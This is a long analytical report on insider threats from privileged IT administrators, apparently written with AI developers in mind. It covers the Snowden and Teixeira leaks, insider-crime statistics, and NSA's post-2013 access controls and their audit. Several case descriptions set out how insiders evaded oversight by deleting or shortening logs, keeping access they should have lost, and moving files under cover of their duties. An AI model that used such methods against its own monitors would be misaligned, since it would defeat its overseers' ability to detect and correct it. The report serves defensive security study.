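Teixeira's superiors had made it easier for him to leak classified material. The inspector general found that the unit gave its IT staff weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered, and criticised the practice for blurring the rule that people see only what they need to know. On night shifts, staff sometimes worked alone for hours in a building that held classified material, and nobody monitored what they printed.

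In March 2018, before Teixeira enlisted, his high school suspended him after a classmate overheard him talking about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats. He said he had been referring to a video game. Local police turned down his applications for a firearms permit because of the incident. When he applied again in 2020, he cited his position of trust in the government as a reason to believe him.

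The officials deciding on his clearance received at least some of this information. The inspector general wrote that the unit might have reacted faster to his later behaviour if someone had told it about the potential concerns identified during the clearance process. Because nobody did, his supervisors judged each incident without knowing about the earlier ones.

Supervisors' memos, which prosecutors filed in court, record three incidents:

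- In September 2022 a colleague saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put them in his pocket. His superiors told him to stop taking notes.
- In October, after he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, they ordered him to stop what they called "deep dives" into intelligence. They also offered him the chance to retrain for an intelligence job.
- On 30 January 2023 a sergeant saw him reading intelligence that had nothing to do with his duties.

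Teixeira went on posting until the spring. The inspector general concluded that several officials had intentionally failed to take required action, according to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023). Some knew of several incidents and withheld the full details because they feared the security office would overreact. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* quotes the inspector general's estimate that a proper report would have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed the wing's commander.

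In March 2024 Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. Prosecutors asked for 16 years and eight months in prison, and his lawyers for 11. In November 2024 the judge sentenced him to 15 years.

### Would better vetting have stopped them?

Better vetting might well have kept Snowden out, using information the government already had. The CIA had seen the database entry about him and refused him access, while NSA missed the entry and let him in. If an investigator had telephoned his former supervisors in 2011, NSA could have learned of the same concerns. But the House Intelligence Committee was unsure whether NSA would have treated him differently in 2009 had it known.

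The uncertainty is reasonable, because a thorough reinvestigation would have found that Snowden was an arrogant technician who ignored instructions, but not that he planned to leak. He began downloading 14 months after the investigators finished. Many administrators argue with their managers and never steal anything, so an agency that refused all of them would lose many useful staff to keep out a few thieves.

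Officials knew about a worrying incident in Teixeira's recent past when they cleared him as a teenager. That decision may have been defensible given his age, but they failed to ask his unit to watch him more closely. A phone call to his commander might have corrected that. A longer investigation would not have, because officials already knew about the incident.

Continuous vetting would have helped little in either case, because it does not check the CIA personnel files on Snowden or the Air Force supervisors' memos on Teixeira, where the useful evidence was. The people who worked beside them were best placed to spot trouble. In 2012, one of Snowden's fellow administrators noticed that his personal drive held far more data than most people's and asked why. Snowden gave the plausible answer that it was for his work, and nobody pursued the matter further.

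### Did it matter that they were administrators?

Being an administrator helped Snowden in three ways. His privileges let him search other people's drives, which an ordinary employee could not have done. His knowledge of the logs helped him choose which machine to copy from. His duties also gave him cover, because moving extra files doesn't look unusual for an administrator who moves files all day, and NSA's systems raised no alert about abnormal traffic. He does not seem to have edited the logs, since NSA was able to reconstruct his methods from its records afterwards, so the public evidence doesn't show him using the most dangerous of the powers discussed earlier.

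Teixeira, by contrast, is a weak example of a rogue administrator. Nothing in the published account of his crimes required special permissions. He searched, read, typed and printed, as any cleared analyst at a similar terminal could have done. His IT job mattered because it gave him the clearance and the terminal. The Air Force gave technicians a high clearance because they might see secrets while repairing the system, but the clearance also let them browse the network. An AI developer could repeat the mistake by vetting its administrators thoroughly and then letting them open any file because they had passed.

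### Which other controls would have worked?

The House Intelligence Committee named three measures that would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he removed: automatically detecting bulk-downloading tools, disabling drives and ports on the computers of people who did not need them, and requiring a second person to approve any transfer to removable media. None requires knowing anything about an employee's character. NSA adopted versions of all three in a long and troubled programme of reforms. The controls on drives and transfers look the strongest, because Snowden could have rewritten his scripts to download more slowly but would still have had to get the files out of the building. However, a colleague willing to share credentials might also approve a transfer without looking closely, and Snowden was good at persuading colleagues to help him.

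Controls on printing would have caught only the later part of Teixeira's leak, because he copied the earlier material out by hand. Limits on what his account could open would have covered both methods, and so would an alert on searches unrelated to his job. According to prosecutors, he searched a classified system in July 2022 for the names of mass shootings in the United States, which no network repair could have required. His supervisors already had a duty to report him, but several did not.

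### Leakers and recruits of a foreign state

Neither man is known to have been recruited by a foreign power. Snowden is not charged with spying for one, and he denies having given the Russian government anything. The House Intelligence Committee cited a Russian legislator's remark that Snowden "did share intelligence", but the remark came from a radio interview, and the committee's evidence on foreign influence is almost entirely redacted. The committee also noted that the intelligence agencies' damage assessment did not address whether he was a foreign agent. Teixeira wanted an audience of online friends.

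The cases show what a foreign service could have obtained by recruiting someone in the same job. Snowden copied files for about ten months, and his method would have worked equally well for a spy. NSA learned of the theft only as the first article appeared, and a spy would have had no reason to publish. If Snowden had given the files to a foreign government and kept coming to work, he might have continued copying them for years.

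The two cases are almost no help in predicting whom a foreign service would recruit. Both men drew attention to themselves, Snowden by quarrelling with senior managers and Teixeira by asking questions at briefings. A foreign service can tell its recruit to avoid such behaviour. It may also prefer someone with debts or a threatened relative, and the published accounts identify neither as a cause in these cases. Insiders who publish what they leak are also the most likely to become known, so a company that based its vetting on these two men would be preparing for insiders who make their leaks public.

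In its instructions on the 2014 intelligence budget, the House committee directed the Director of National Intelligence to review whether finding potential leakers required different information from what background investigations and monitoring already collected to find traditional security threats. Snowden's last polygraph, for example, covered counter-intelligence, so the examiners were right to pass him if he was not working for a foreign service.

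## Are administrators over-represented among insiders who do serious harm?

The Snowden and Teixeira cases are too few to show how often administrators turn on their employers, but researchers have collected larger sets of insider cases. In these, administrators account for a large share of recorded computer sabotage but almost none of the recorded theft of intellectual property. The main collection of American spy cases does not separate administrators from other staff. Administrators are over-represented only if their share of offenders exceeds their share of the workforce, and researchers have rarely known the workforce share.

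### Sabotage

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) gives the most detailed figures on sabotage. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, jointly examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which a current or former member of staff used computers to sabotage an American organisation or harm a particular person. They found the incidents in news databases, court databases and the Secret Service's own investigations, and left out cases in which the main aim was money or theft.

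Eighty-six per cent of the saboteurs held or had held technical posts. System administrators made up 38 per cent, programmers 21 per cent, and engineers and IT specialists 14 per cent each. Employers gave 57 per cent of the saboteurs administrator access when they hired them, and another 33 per cent some other kind of privileged access.

One of the administrators worked for a defence manufacturer whose network he had built alone, and he resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the company's manufacturing onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. He also planted a logic bomb, a hidden program set to do damage later. After the company dismissed him for abusing his co-workers, the logic bomb deleted the last copy of the software. The company estimated its loss at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

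Most of the other incidents cost far less. Forty-two per cent of the organisations lost $20,000 or less, and only 11 per cent reported losing more than $1 million. The 38 per cent is therefore administrators' share of all saboteurs in the study, including many who did little damage.

Fifty-nine per cent of the saboteurs had already left their employers when they attacked, so a vetting scheme that stopped checking people on their last day would no longer have covered them. Only 43 per cent still had authorised access at the time, and 85 per cent of those hired with administrator access no longer legitimately held it. Some got in because nobody had closed their accounts, and others used a colleague's password or an account they had secretly created.

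The way the researchers chose their cases probably raised the technical share. An incident had to involve the misuse of a computer system or its data, so setting fire to a warehouse would not have counted. Information and telecommunications companies, which presumably employ many technical staff, made up 63 per cent of the victims. Keeney and colleagues warned that their cases might not be representative, partly because organisations are reluctant to report insiders. Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, objected that the researchers could only study attacks that somebody had noticed, and that people notice a disrupted network far more readily than a theft. The study's figures support him, since 42 per cent of the incidents came to light because a system failed.

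A smaller count supports the same conclusion. In a 2008 note, CERT reported that insiders had used programming techniques in 15 of the more than 200 cases then in its database. Five of those 15 insiders were system administrators and two were programmers.

### Theft of intellectual property

By contrast, CERT's researchers had no cases of system administrators stealing intellectual property, though a few cases involved other IT staff. Their chapter in InformIT's *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* calls it a misconception that administrators are the biggest threat for this kind of theft, which at an AI developer would include theft of both model weights and training methods.

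The insiders who stole information were usually scientists, engineers, programmers or salespeople. They took information they already used in their work, mostly as they were leaving the organisation. Very few planned to sell it. Most wanted it for a new job, a competing business of their own, or a foreign government or organisation.

That helps to explain why administrators are missing. Chemists can use a stolen formula in their next job, but an administrator who copied it would usually have to find a buyer. The explanation may not apply to model weights. A foreign state with its own engineers could run a stolen model without the thief's help, so it might find an administrator as useful as a researcher.

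The thefts also seem to have cost more than the sabotage. The median estimated loss from theft was $337,000, and a few very large cases raised the average to about $13.5 million. The estimates for the two crimes are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that administrators are most prominent in the less costly one, sabotage.

CERT's count of zero administrators among intellectual property thieves is good evidence that administrators do not dominate this crime, but not that they commit it less often than their colleagues. By 2011 CERT had recorded more than 80 such thefts. If administrators made up 2 per cent of the victims' staff, an invented figure, and stole exactly as often as everybody else, the chance that none of 80 thieves would be an administrator is 0.98^80, or about one in five.

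The researchers also acknowledged that their cases included only thieves who were caught, and that administrators might be stealing undetected. This is a serious possibility because many administrators can alter the logs that would expose them.

### American spies

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, known as PERSEREC, has kept a database of American spies for three decades. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, used open sources to analyse 209 people who began espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. She sorted them into five broad occupational fields and three periods. Adding the periods together gives these totals:

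| Occupational field | People | Share of the 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Communications and intelligence | 60 | 29% |
| Scientific and professional | 48 | 23% |
| General and technical | 43 | 21% |
| Functional support and administrative | 31 | 15% |
| Miscellaneous | 27 | 13% |

None of these fields corresponds to computer administrators, who might fall under communications, technical work or support, so the totals can't show whether administrators spy more than other people.

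However, the Cold War figures may include the predecessors of today's administrators. John Walker, whose case led to the creation of PERSEREC, was a Navy radioman who handled codes and spied for the Soviet Union for nearly two decades. Like an administrator today, he looked after a system that carried other people's secrets. Communications and intelligence staff made up 37 per cent of those who began spying before 1980, but only 18 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later.

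Many of the more recent offenders were not insiders in the usual sense. Forty-three per cent of those who began in 1990 or later held no security clearance when they started, and their occupations included boat pilot, car dealer and pizza-parlour clerk. Herbig counted leaks, illegal exports, economic espionage and acting as an unregistered foreign agent alongside classic spying, so some of these people never needed access to a government network. She also noted that other spies had undoubtedly gone undiscovered or had not been made public.

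### Recent cases among administrators and security staff

Five recent cases show how difficult it is to count administrators by job title.

Abraham Lemma was an IT contractor for the State Department, the Justice Department and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. contractor admits passing U.S. top-secret information to Ethiopia* (2026), he pleaded guilty on 3 November 2026 to conspiring to transmit national defence information to a foreign government. An FBI official said Lemma had admitted that Ethiopian officials used the intelligence he gave them in military operations. The judge is due to sentence him on 14 April 2027. If the court accepts his plea agreement, his prison term will be at least 10 years and at most 21 years and 10 months.

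CNN's *Federal contractor charged with sending classified US information to Ethiopia* (2023) reported investigators' original allegations that Lemma had copied text from at least 85 intelligence reports, removed classification markings and put files on discs. The State Department found the evidence in a security review it had started because of Teixeira's arrest.

It is unclear whether Lemma should count as an administrator. Prosecutors described him as a help-desk technician when they announced his arrest in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested on Espionage Charges*. Three years later, prosecutors said he had used his position as an "IT administrator" to remove classified information, according to Outlook India's *US Contractor Spied For Ethiopia, Handed Over Top-Secret Files On Armed Conflict*. They said he had also carried handwritten notes out, which requires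 no special permissions.

Nathan Laatsch worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who leak secrets. Good Morning America's *Intelligence agency IT specialist charged with attempting to provide classified information* described him as a data scientist and IT specialist for information security. Gokmen (2026), in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*, reported that Laatsch had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government and then handed them to an undercover FBI agent posing as its representative. He transcribed material at his workstation, left a thumb drive in a park and later hid copies in his clothing. He pleaded guilty in August 2026. The judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027, and the maximum penalty is life in prison.

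Joshua Schulte, a software developer at the CIA, had administrator rights over some of his team's servers. Managers removed some of those rights after he quarrelled with a colleague, but he kept a way to regain access. Prosecutors said that in April 2016 he used it to copy an archive of the agency's hacking tools and then deleted logs to hide what he had done. WikiLeaks published material from the archive the following year. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, after an earlier jury had failed to agree on the main charges. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for those crimes and for possessing child sexual abuse images.

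Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti, had administrator access to its cloud accounts. In December 2020 he downloaded gigabytes of company data, shortened how long the system kept its logs, and changed file names to make colleagues look responsible. While working on Ubiquiti's response to the theft, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded about $2 million from the company. He pleaded guilty in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

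Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for governments. He sold several of its secret tools to a Russian broker. He had an executive's authority and very broad access to the company's secure network, and he oversaw an internal inquiry into a leak while he was selling the tools. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years.

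Lemma and Laatsch had the job titles closest to an administrator's, but published accounts of their crimes describe little that required special permissions. Schulte and Sharp were developers and Williams was a manager, yet all three had unusually broad access. Schulte and Sharp also interfered with the records of what they had done. Sorting these cases by job title would probably count the wrong people as administrators. The older studies could have the same problem, because a programmer with administrator access may be listed in their tables only as a programmer.

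### Cases at AI companies

The best-known cases at AI companies involve engineers who worked on the technology itself. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, wrote software for the supercomputers the company uses to train its models. According to prosecutors, he pasted confidential material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's chips and the software that links them. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

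Ding worked on infrastructure, so a loose definition might count him as an administrator. But as prosecutors described it, the theft relied on documents he could already open and an ordinary laptop.

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok model. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI and had tried to hide it by renaming files and deleting records. The following month a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to preserve the status quo during the case and did not decide whether he had stolen anything.

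If xAI's allegations about Li are true, both men fit CERT's description of intellectual-property thieves, because each understood the material and had a use for it elsewhere. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder, who has pleaded not guilty, was also not an administrator, according to the public account of his case.

Still, three public cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and companies find some kinds of theft more easily than others. An employer has a reason to examine an engineer's laptop when he leaves for a competitor, but would have no similar reason to investigate an administrator who copied weights for a foreign intelligence service and stayed in the same job.

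### From a share to a rate

To tell which employees are most likely to be caught as insiders, researchers need to know how many people hold each job, as well as having a complete list of cases. In *Control & Computer Security*, a conversation with the AI-safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly said that there were four million US clearance holders and that few incidents reach the news. He did not think anybody knew whether the government was good at stopping insiders, because there was no benchmark. Comparing administrators with everybody else is harder, since researchers would also need to know how many of those four million people are administrators.

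An example with invented figures shows why this matters. In it, a group of companies with 10,000 staff catches 20 harmful insiders over ten years.

| Group | Staff | Insiders caught | Share of those caught | Caught per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 300 | 4 | 20% | 13.3 |
| Researchers and engineers | 2,500 | 10 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Everyone else | 7,200 | 6 | 30% | 0.8 |

Researchers and engineers make up half of those caught, but the companies caught administrators at more than three times the rate of researchers and engineers. If the companies could vet only 300 people, the rate would be more useful than the share, because they could use it to estimate how many harmful insiders a group of that size would contain. They would also have to consider how much damage each one could do.

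The measured rate depends on what share of harmful insiders the companies catch in each group, so the same 10 caught researchers and four caught administrators could reflect very different rates of harm. Suppose the companies catch half of the harmful researchers but only a quarter of the harmful administrators, who know how to hide. There would then be 20 harmful researchers and 16 harmful administrators, and the administrators' rate would be nearly seven times as high. If the companies instead watch administrators closely, they might catch 80 per cent of the harmful ones but only 20 per cent of the harmful researchers, who mostly pass on secrets in conversation. There would then be 50 harmful researchers and five harmful administrators, and the researchers' rate would be slightly higher.

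The definition of an administrator can have just as large an effect. If 1,000 of the 2,500 researchers also had root access and none of them was among the ten caught, counting them as administrators would cut the administrators' rate to 3.1 per 1,000 and raise the remaining researchers' rate to 6.7.

The figures on sabotage support a conclusion even without the exact share of staff who were administrators. Keeney and colleagues' 38 per cent would be proportionate only if administrators made up 38 per cent of the staff at the organisations attacked. That is possible at a tiny internet provider but hard to believe of the victims as a whole, so administrators were almost certainly over-represented among detected saboteurs. The figures on theft and spying don't support a conclusion in either direction, so we can't tell from them whether an administrator at an AI developer is more likely than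 a researcher to steal its weights.

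## What did US intelligence agencies change for privileged users after 2013, and did it work?

After Snowden's leaks, NSA treated its administrators as a special risk without waiting for better statistics on insiders. It planned to employ far fewer of them, stop them working alone in sensitive places, and record more of what they did. In 2016, auditors found that NSA had carried out some of these plans but could not show that fewer people had privileged access. There is much less public evidence about changes to how the government vets people.

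### The rules that already existed

The government had started preparing for insider threats before Snowden copied any documents. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. President Obama responded with *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), which required every agency with access to classified networks to appoint a senior official for the problem, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance every year. The order also gave the director of NSA, the agency Snowden later took documents from, joint responsibility with the Secretary of Defense for technical policy on safeguarding classified networks and for checking whether other agencies followed it.

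A task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence had a year to write minimum standards. Obama issued them on 21 November 2012, about six weeks late. They appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), which also includes later material. Each agency had to be able to monitor what users did on all its classified networks. Cleared employees had to agree in writing to this monitoring and take training within 30 days of starting. Security, computing and personnel departments had to give insider-threat staff access to relevant files, including polygraph reports, print logs and disciplinary records. That last rule could have brought together what Teixeira's unit knew about him, if his supervisors had reported it.

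The standards came too late to stop Snowden, who had begun copying files four months earlier. Agencies then had 180 days to set up their programmes. That period ended on 20 May 2013 if counted from the date of Obama's memorandum, in the same month that Snowden flew to Hong Kong.

The standards also had no separate rule for administrators. They restricted who could see the monitoring methods and results, which helps if the people running the network are denied that access. Otherwise, they treated an administrator who could turn off the monitoring like any other cleared employee.

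Many agencies were slow to comply. In 2018 the task force completed a guide to more advanced programmes, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center published answers to common questions about it. One question was why the guide was coming out while many departments were still working to meet the minimum standards, which were by then more than five years old.

### The plan to cut administrators by 90 per cent

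General Alexander, NSA's director, told the House Intelligence Committee on 18 June 2013 that a system administrator's duties included setting up "the auditing", and that it was a huge problem when an administrator misused their authority. According to The Washington Times (2013), he estimated that NSA had about 1,000 administrators with access like Snowden's. Most were contractors.

That August he announced that the agency was cutting its administrators by about 90 per cent, though "not fast enough", iTnews' *NSA to fire nearly all sysadmins* reported. Taken literally, a cut of that size would have left about 100. The Washington Times reported that the cuts would take several years, as NSA moved to a cloud system in which machines would move and store sensitive data. NSA said the work had begun before Snowden's leaks and that the leaks had only sped it up.

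The plan to cut administrators by 90 per cent and automate their work made sense as a response to Snowden, whose official task of moving files had given him cover for copying them. If software moves the files, a person who moves them looks suspicious. But whoever maintains that software in effect holds its permissions, so the cut could leave each remaining administrator with more power.

Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that any administrator believed 90 per cent of the job could be automated, or that automating it would improve security. He expected an agency with so much computing power to keep needing thousands of administrators. He supported the aim, however, arguing in *Protecting Against Leakers* that the best defence is to limit the number of people an organisation has to trust. He credited Alexander with doing this, though too late.

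No public evidence shows that NSA achieved the cut in system administrators. The later audit found that the number of privileged users was rising, but that category also includes people in other roles, and NSA redacted the figures. The number of administrators may have fallen while other kinds of privileged access spread.

### Two-person control

Alexander also told the committee that NSA was working on a two-person rule for administrators. In *NSA Implementing Fix To Prevent Snowden-Like Security Breach* (Welna, 2014), Lonny Anderson, the agency's chief information officer, described how it would work. An administrator would enter the room with a colleague, get the key to an equipment rack from someone else, and call yet another person before changing the operating software. Someone who wanted to steal data would need to persuade or deceive several people instead of one.

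NSA applied the same idea to removable media. In June 2013, some of its computers still had USB ports that accepted thumb drives. By September, Anderson told NPR (*Officials*, 2013), all of those computers were in areas under two-person control. This reform dealt most directly with how Snowden got the files out of the building.

Two-person control of rooms took longer to put in place. Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, quoted Alexander as saying that NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix, and that the Pentagon and other intelligence agencies would adopt the rule after NSA had tried it. A year after the leaks, Anderson told Welna that the agency was "not completely there yet".

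Two-person control is also expensive. Schneier estimated that it can double personnel costs, and Anderson conceded that having staff watch one another continuously would bring the agency "to its knees". But racks are rarely opened, and a second person can be present when they are without following the administrator around all day.

Bill Binney, a former NSA technical director, thought the approach was crazy because people fall asleep and need bathroom breaks. He told Welna that in the early 1990s he had proposed software to monitor every keystroke on the NSA's computers, and that colleagues had rejected it because they did not want to be watched. He believed the software would have caught Snowden at once.

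Anderson disagreed. One reason comes from an official who told NPR that people did see Snowden moving documents, "but it was his job". To raise an alarm, software would have had to compare the files he moved with the ones he had been told to move. Still, Binney had a point about volume, since a program can easily detect an account downloading thousands of pages in order, as Snowden's did.

NSA also began tagging sensitive documents so that only people who needed to see them could open them, and supervisors could see what readers did with them. Officials told NPR that Snowden's documents had been in a shared location on NSA's internal network, open to anyone with the right Top Secret clearance. Agencies had made such material widely available because they had failed to share information before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tagging could bring that problem back, but it limits ordinary readers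 as well as administrators, provided that administrators cannot change the tags.

### The President's Review Group

In December 2013 the President's Review Group, a panel of five that Obama had appointed to examine US surveillance, recommended changes to vetting and access. For vetting, it proposed that only government employees or a non-profit corporation carry out background investigations, which would have excluded companies like the one that investigated Snowden. It also proposed replacing periodic checks with continuous monitoring of cleared staff, using credit ratings, arrests, court proceedings and data from insider-threat programmes. Continuous monitoring became policy, and by 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders.

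Only one of the group's security recommendations singled out computer staff. It proposed "administrative access" clearances, which would let IT and support workers do their jobs without unnecessary access to intelligence or policy papers. It did not call for investigating these workers more deeply. Eight years later, Teixeira's IT job still came with a clearance that let him browse intelligence reports, so the recommendation had made no difference, at least in his case.

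Other proposals would have limited access for everyone. Staff access to information would depend on what their work required, and software would restrict who could open or use each document and keep a record. The group also wanted network traffic recorded and checked for unusual activity, and an independent team to report annually on the networks' security. Two years after Obama signed Executive Order 13587, the group urged the government to implement it fully and as soon as possible.

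Another proposal was to trial an "Access Score" for each cleared person, based on the sensitivity of the information they could see and the number of special programmes they had joined. Like position designation, it measures what a person could reveal, not how trustworthy they seem. But it would miss much of an administrator's power, because someone with root access to a server and no special programmes could score low while being able to read everything on the machine.

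### The audit of NSA's reforms

NSA organised its response to Snowden into 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives, which tightened controls on computers and data and increased oversight of staff. The director wanted them finished by June 2015. That month NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. Congress then required the Defense Department's inspector general to check.

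The best public evidence on whether the reforms worked is the resulting audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). It was secret until June 2017, when a Freedom of Information Act request produced a redacted version, according to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017).

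Between January and July 2016, the auditors examined seven privileged-access initiatives that they considered especially important. They visited NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not choose the sites at random, so the findings may not hold for the rest of the agency.

| Initiative | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
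| Design a new system-administration model | Effective |
| Count administrators and remove unneeded privileges | Effective |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of staff who may use removable media to transfer data | Not effective |
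| Use technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |

The new model sorted administrators into tiers by task, so that fewer would have the widest permissions. NSA finished designing it in December 2014 and issued a detailed policy on privileged access in January 2016, as the audit began.

#### The missing starting count

When Snowden left, NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure based on a spreadsheet that staff kept by hand, but it no longer had the spreadsheet by the time of the audit. NSA recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013, but despite repeated requests, its officials could not document how many privileged users there had been before or after the reduction, or how many they had removed.

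NSA's deputy chief information officer told the Department of Defense Inspector General that NSA had arbitrarily removed privileged access from a group of users, whose number is redacted, and required them to reapply by email between July and September 2013. Officials said they considered each user's justification before restoring access, and several users confirmed to the auditors that they had gone through this process. The other privileged users did not have to reapply.

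The auditors thought the exercise had given NSA a sound starting count for making reductions. NSA instead used the count as proof that it had already reduced its number of privileged users. That number then rose steadily until May 2016, when the audit's timeline ends.

For example, using invented figures, an agency that has lost its list of privileged users might guess that it had 5,000. It makes everyone reapply, approves 3,000 and announces a 40 per cent cut. If the true number had been 2,900, the agency has added 100 people. If the 3,000 later grow to 3,600, the only change the agency can document is a 20 per cent increase.

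NSA made the same mistake with its data transfer agents, the staff who may use removable media to move files on or off a system. It also tracked them in handwritten or hand-typed records, and the list had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's leaks. In January 2014, NSA required everyone who wanted this permission to apply. By March it had received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of the previous number of agents, so it declared the reduction complete. The number of agents then grew over the next 12 months. The deputy chief information officer said the real purpose had been to overhaul how NSA identified and vetted these agents, not to reduce their number.

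That may still have been worth doing, because an organisation cannot vet its privileged users, or withdraw their access in an emergency, until it knows who they are. The auditors objected that NSA had no reliable way to work out how many privileged users it needed. The rising number does not prove carelessness, since NSA may have had more systems to run. An AI developer that planned to vet its administrators first would also have to list them, and might find that the list grew during the vetting.

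#### Racks, log-ins and monitoring

NSA followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter its data centres and machine rooms, but the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at three of the four sites (Texas, Utah and North Carolina). NSA had no guidance on managing the keys and did not watch people and equipment closely enough inside the rooms. This undermined the system Anderson had described, in which an administrator had to get the rack key from somebody else. If the rack was already unlocked, a thief only had to distract or win over the colleague who had come in with them.

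Two-stage authentication requires administrators to prove their identity in two ways when they log in, so a stolen password alone is not enough. NSA started with some of its highest-risk administrators but did not cover all of them. Its officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that they had used no formal process or set criteria to decide whom to include first. Two-stage authentication would make it harder for an insider to use a colleague's account, as the House committee accused Snowden of doing, but it would not limit what administrators could do from their own accounts.

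NSA had also failed to fully implement technology for monitoring privileged users, even though the national standards had required agencies nearly four years earlier to be able to monitor activity on all their classified networks. NSA's director also shared responsibility for protecting those networks across the government. Most of the details of the finding are redacted, so the public cannot tell which activities or groups of users the monitoring missed.

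#### The auditors' explanation and NSA's reply

The auditors blamed poor planning. NSA had no overall strategy for the initiatives and no way to measure whether it had finished them. It did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, when the work was well under way, and it sometimes declared an initiative complete before writing the internal report on it. The deputy chief information officer said that NSA had been more concerned with acting than with assessing specific risks and planning for them.

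NSA asked the auditors to reword that last point using terms such as "tactical" or "sense of urgency". The auditors agreed that the agency had acted under pressure but kept the sentence. The chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, called the agency's progress "a good news story" because it had improved security quickly while still running a vast network whose needs changed daily. He argued that several layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk, but that nothing could eliminate it. He also said finishing everything by June 2015 had not been feasible.

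Smithberger accepted all the recommendations, but his plans did not satisfy the Department of Defense Inspector General. The plans did not extend two-stage authentication to every system and network administrator or automated monitoring to every privileged user. They also did not make clear how NSA would make sure managers approved access requests consistently. The auditors asked for further answers by 27 September 2016.

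The auditors tested whether NSA had done what it told Congress it had done, and some of the initiatives it had reported as complete were only partly complete. NSA was right that no set of controls could remove all risk, but the auditors had not asked for that.

### The Pentagon's review after Teixeira

After Teixeira's arrest in April 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 45-day review of how the department protected classified information. The department published the main results that July and said it had found no single point of failure. Austin ordered commanders to make sure a security office was responsible for every cleared person, to appoint officers to track Top Secret material, and to plan for equipment to detect phones and other devices in secure rooms. A new joint office would oversee user monitoring across the department's networks.

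Most of these measures keep track of people, documents and rooms, and none depends on a deeper background investigation. That suits Teixeira's case, because officials already had the main warning. Tracking documents might have revealed that he was printing pages and taking them home, and monitoring might have caught searches unrelated to his job. But detecting phones would have done little, because he photographed the documents at home.

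There is much less public evidence on how well these measures have worked than on NSA's reforms. Austin set deadlines for many of them, but meeting a deadline proves little, as NSA's completion reports had shown. A useful audit would test whether an IT worker at a base like Teixeira's can still open intelligence reports unrelated to a repair, and whether anyone notices.

### Vetting reforms and access reforms

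The reforms changed vetting mainly by making it continuous. Enrolment figures show that the government introduced continuous vetting, but not that this stopped any administrators from stealing. The public audit of Secure-the-Net doesn't show whether continuous vetting worked either, because all seven initiatives it examined concerned access. Even NSA's re-enrolment of privileged users mostly tested whether people needed their permissions, rather than whether they could be trusted with them.

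There is better evidence about the reforms that limited or monitored access, partly because auditors can check whether a server rack is locked or ask for a list of accounts. The evidence shows that NSA could introduce such controls across a very large organisation, though slowly and with gaps, but not how many thefts they prevented. The strongest case for these controls is that they address known methods of theft, such as Snowden's use of removable media.

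Later cases are a practical test of the reforms. In August 2016, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at NSA. Prosecutors said he had taken classified material home for about two decades, and he pleaded guilty in 2019 to retaining national defence information. Neither his employers' vetting nor controls on removing material had stopped him.

In April 2016, nearly three years after Snowden's leaks, Joshua Schulte used access he should no longer have had to copy the CIA's hacking tools. A CIA task force found the following year that users of the network that held the tools shared administrator passwords and that there were no effective controls on removable media. Part of the CIA still lacked the protections that NSA had made a priority.

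Monitoring worked better in the case of Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who printed a classified report in May 2017 and mailed it to The Intercept. According to the FBI, an internal audit found that six people had printed the report and that, of them, only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept from her work computer. Agents arrested her before The Intercept published its article.

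The NSA may have kept print records before 2013, so its reforms may not fully explain how Winner was caught. The records also did not stop her from taking the report out of the building. She was a linguist and did not have an administrator's control over the logs.

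## How do other industries screen administrators who are private employees?

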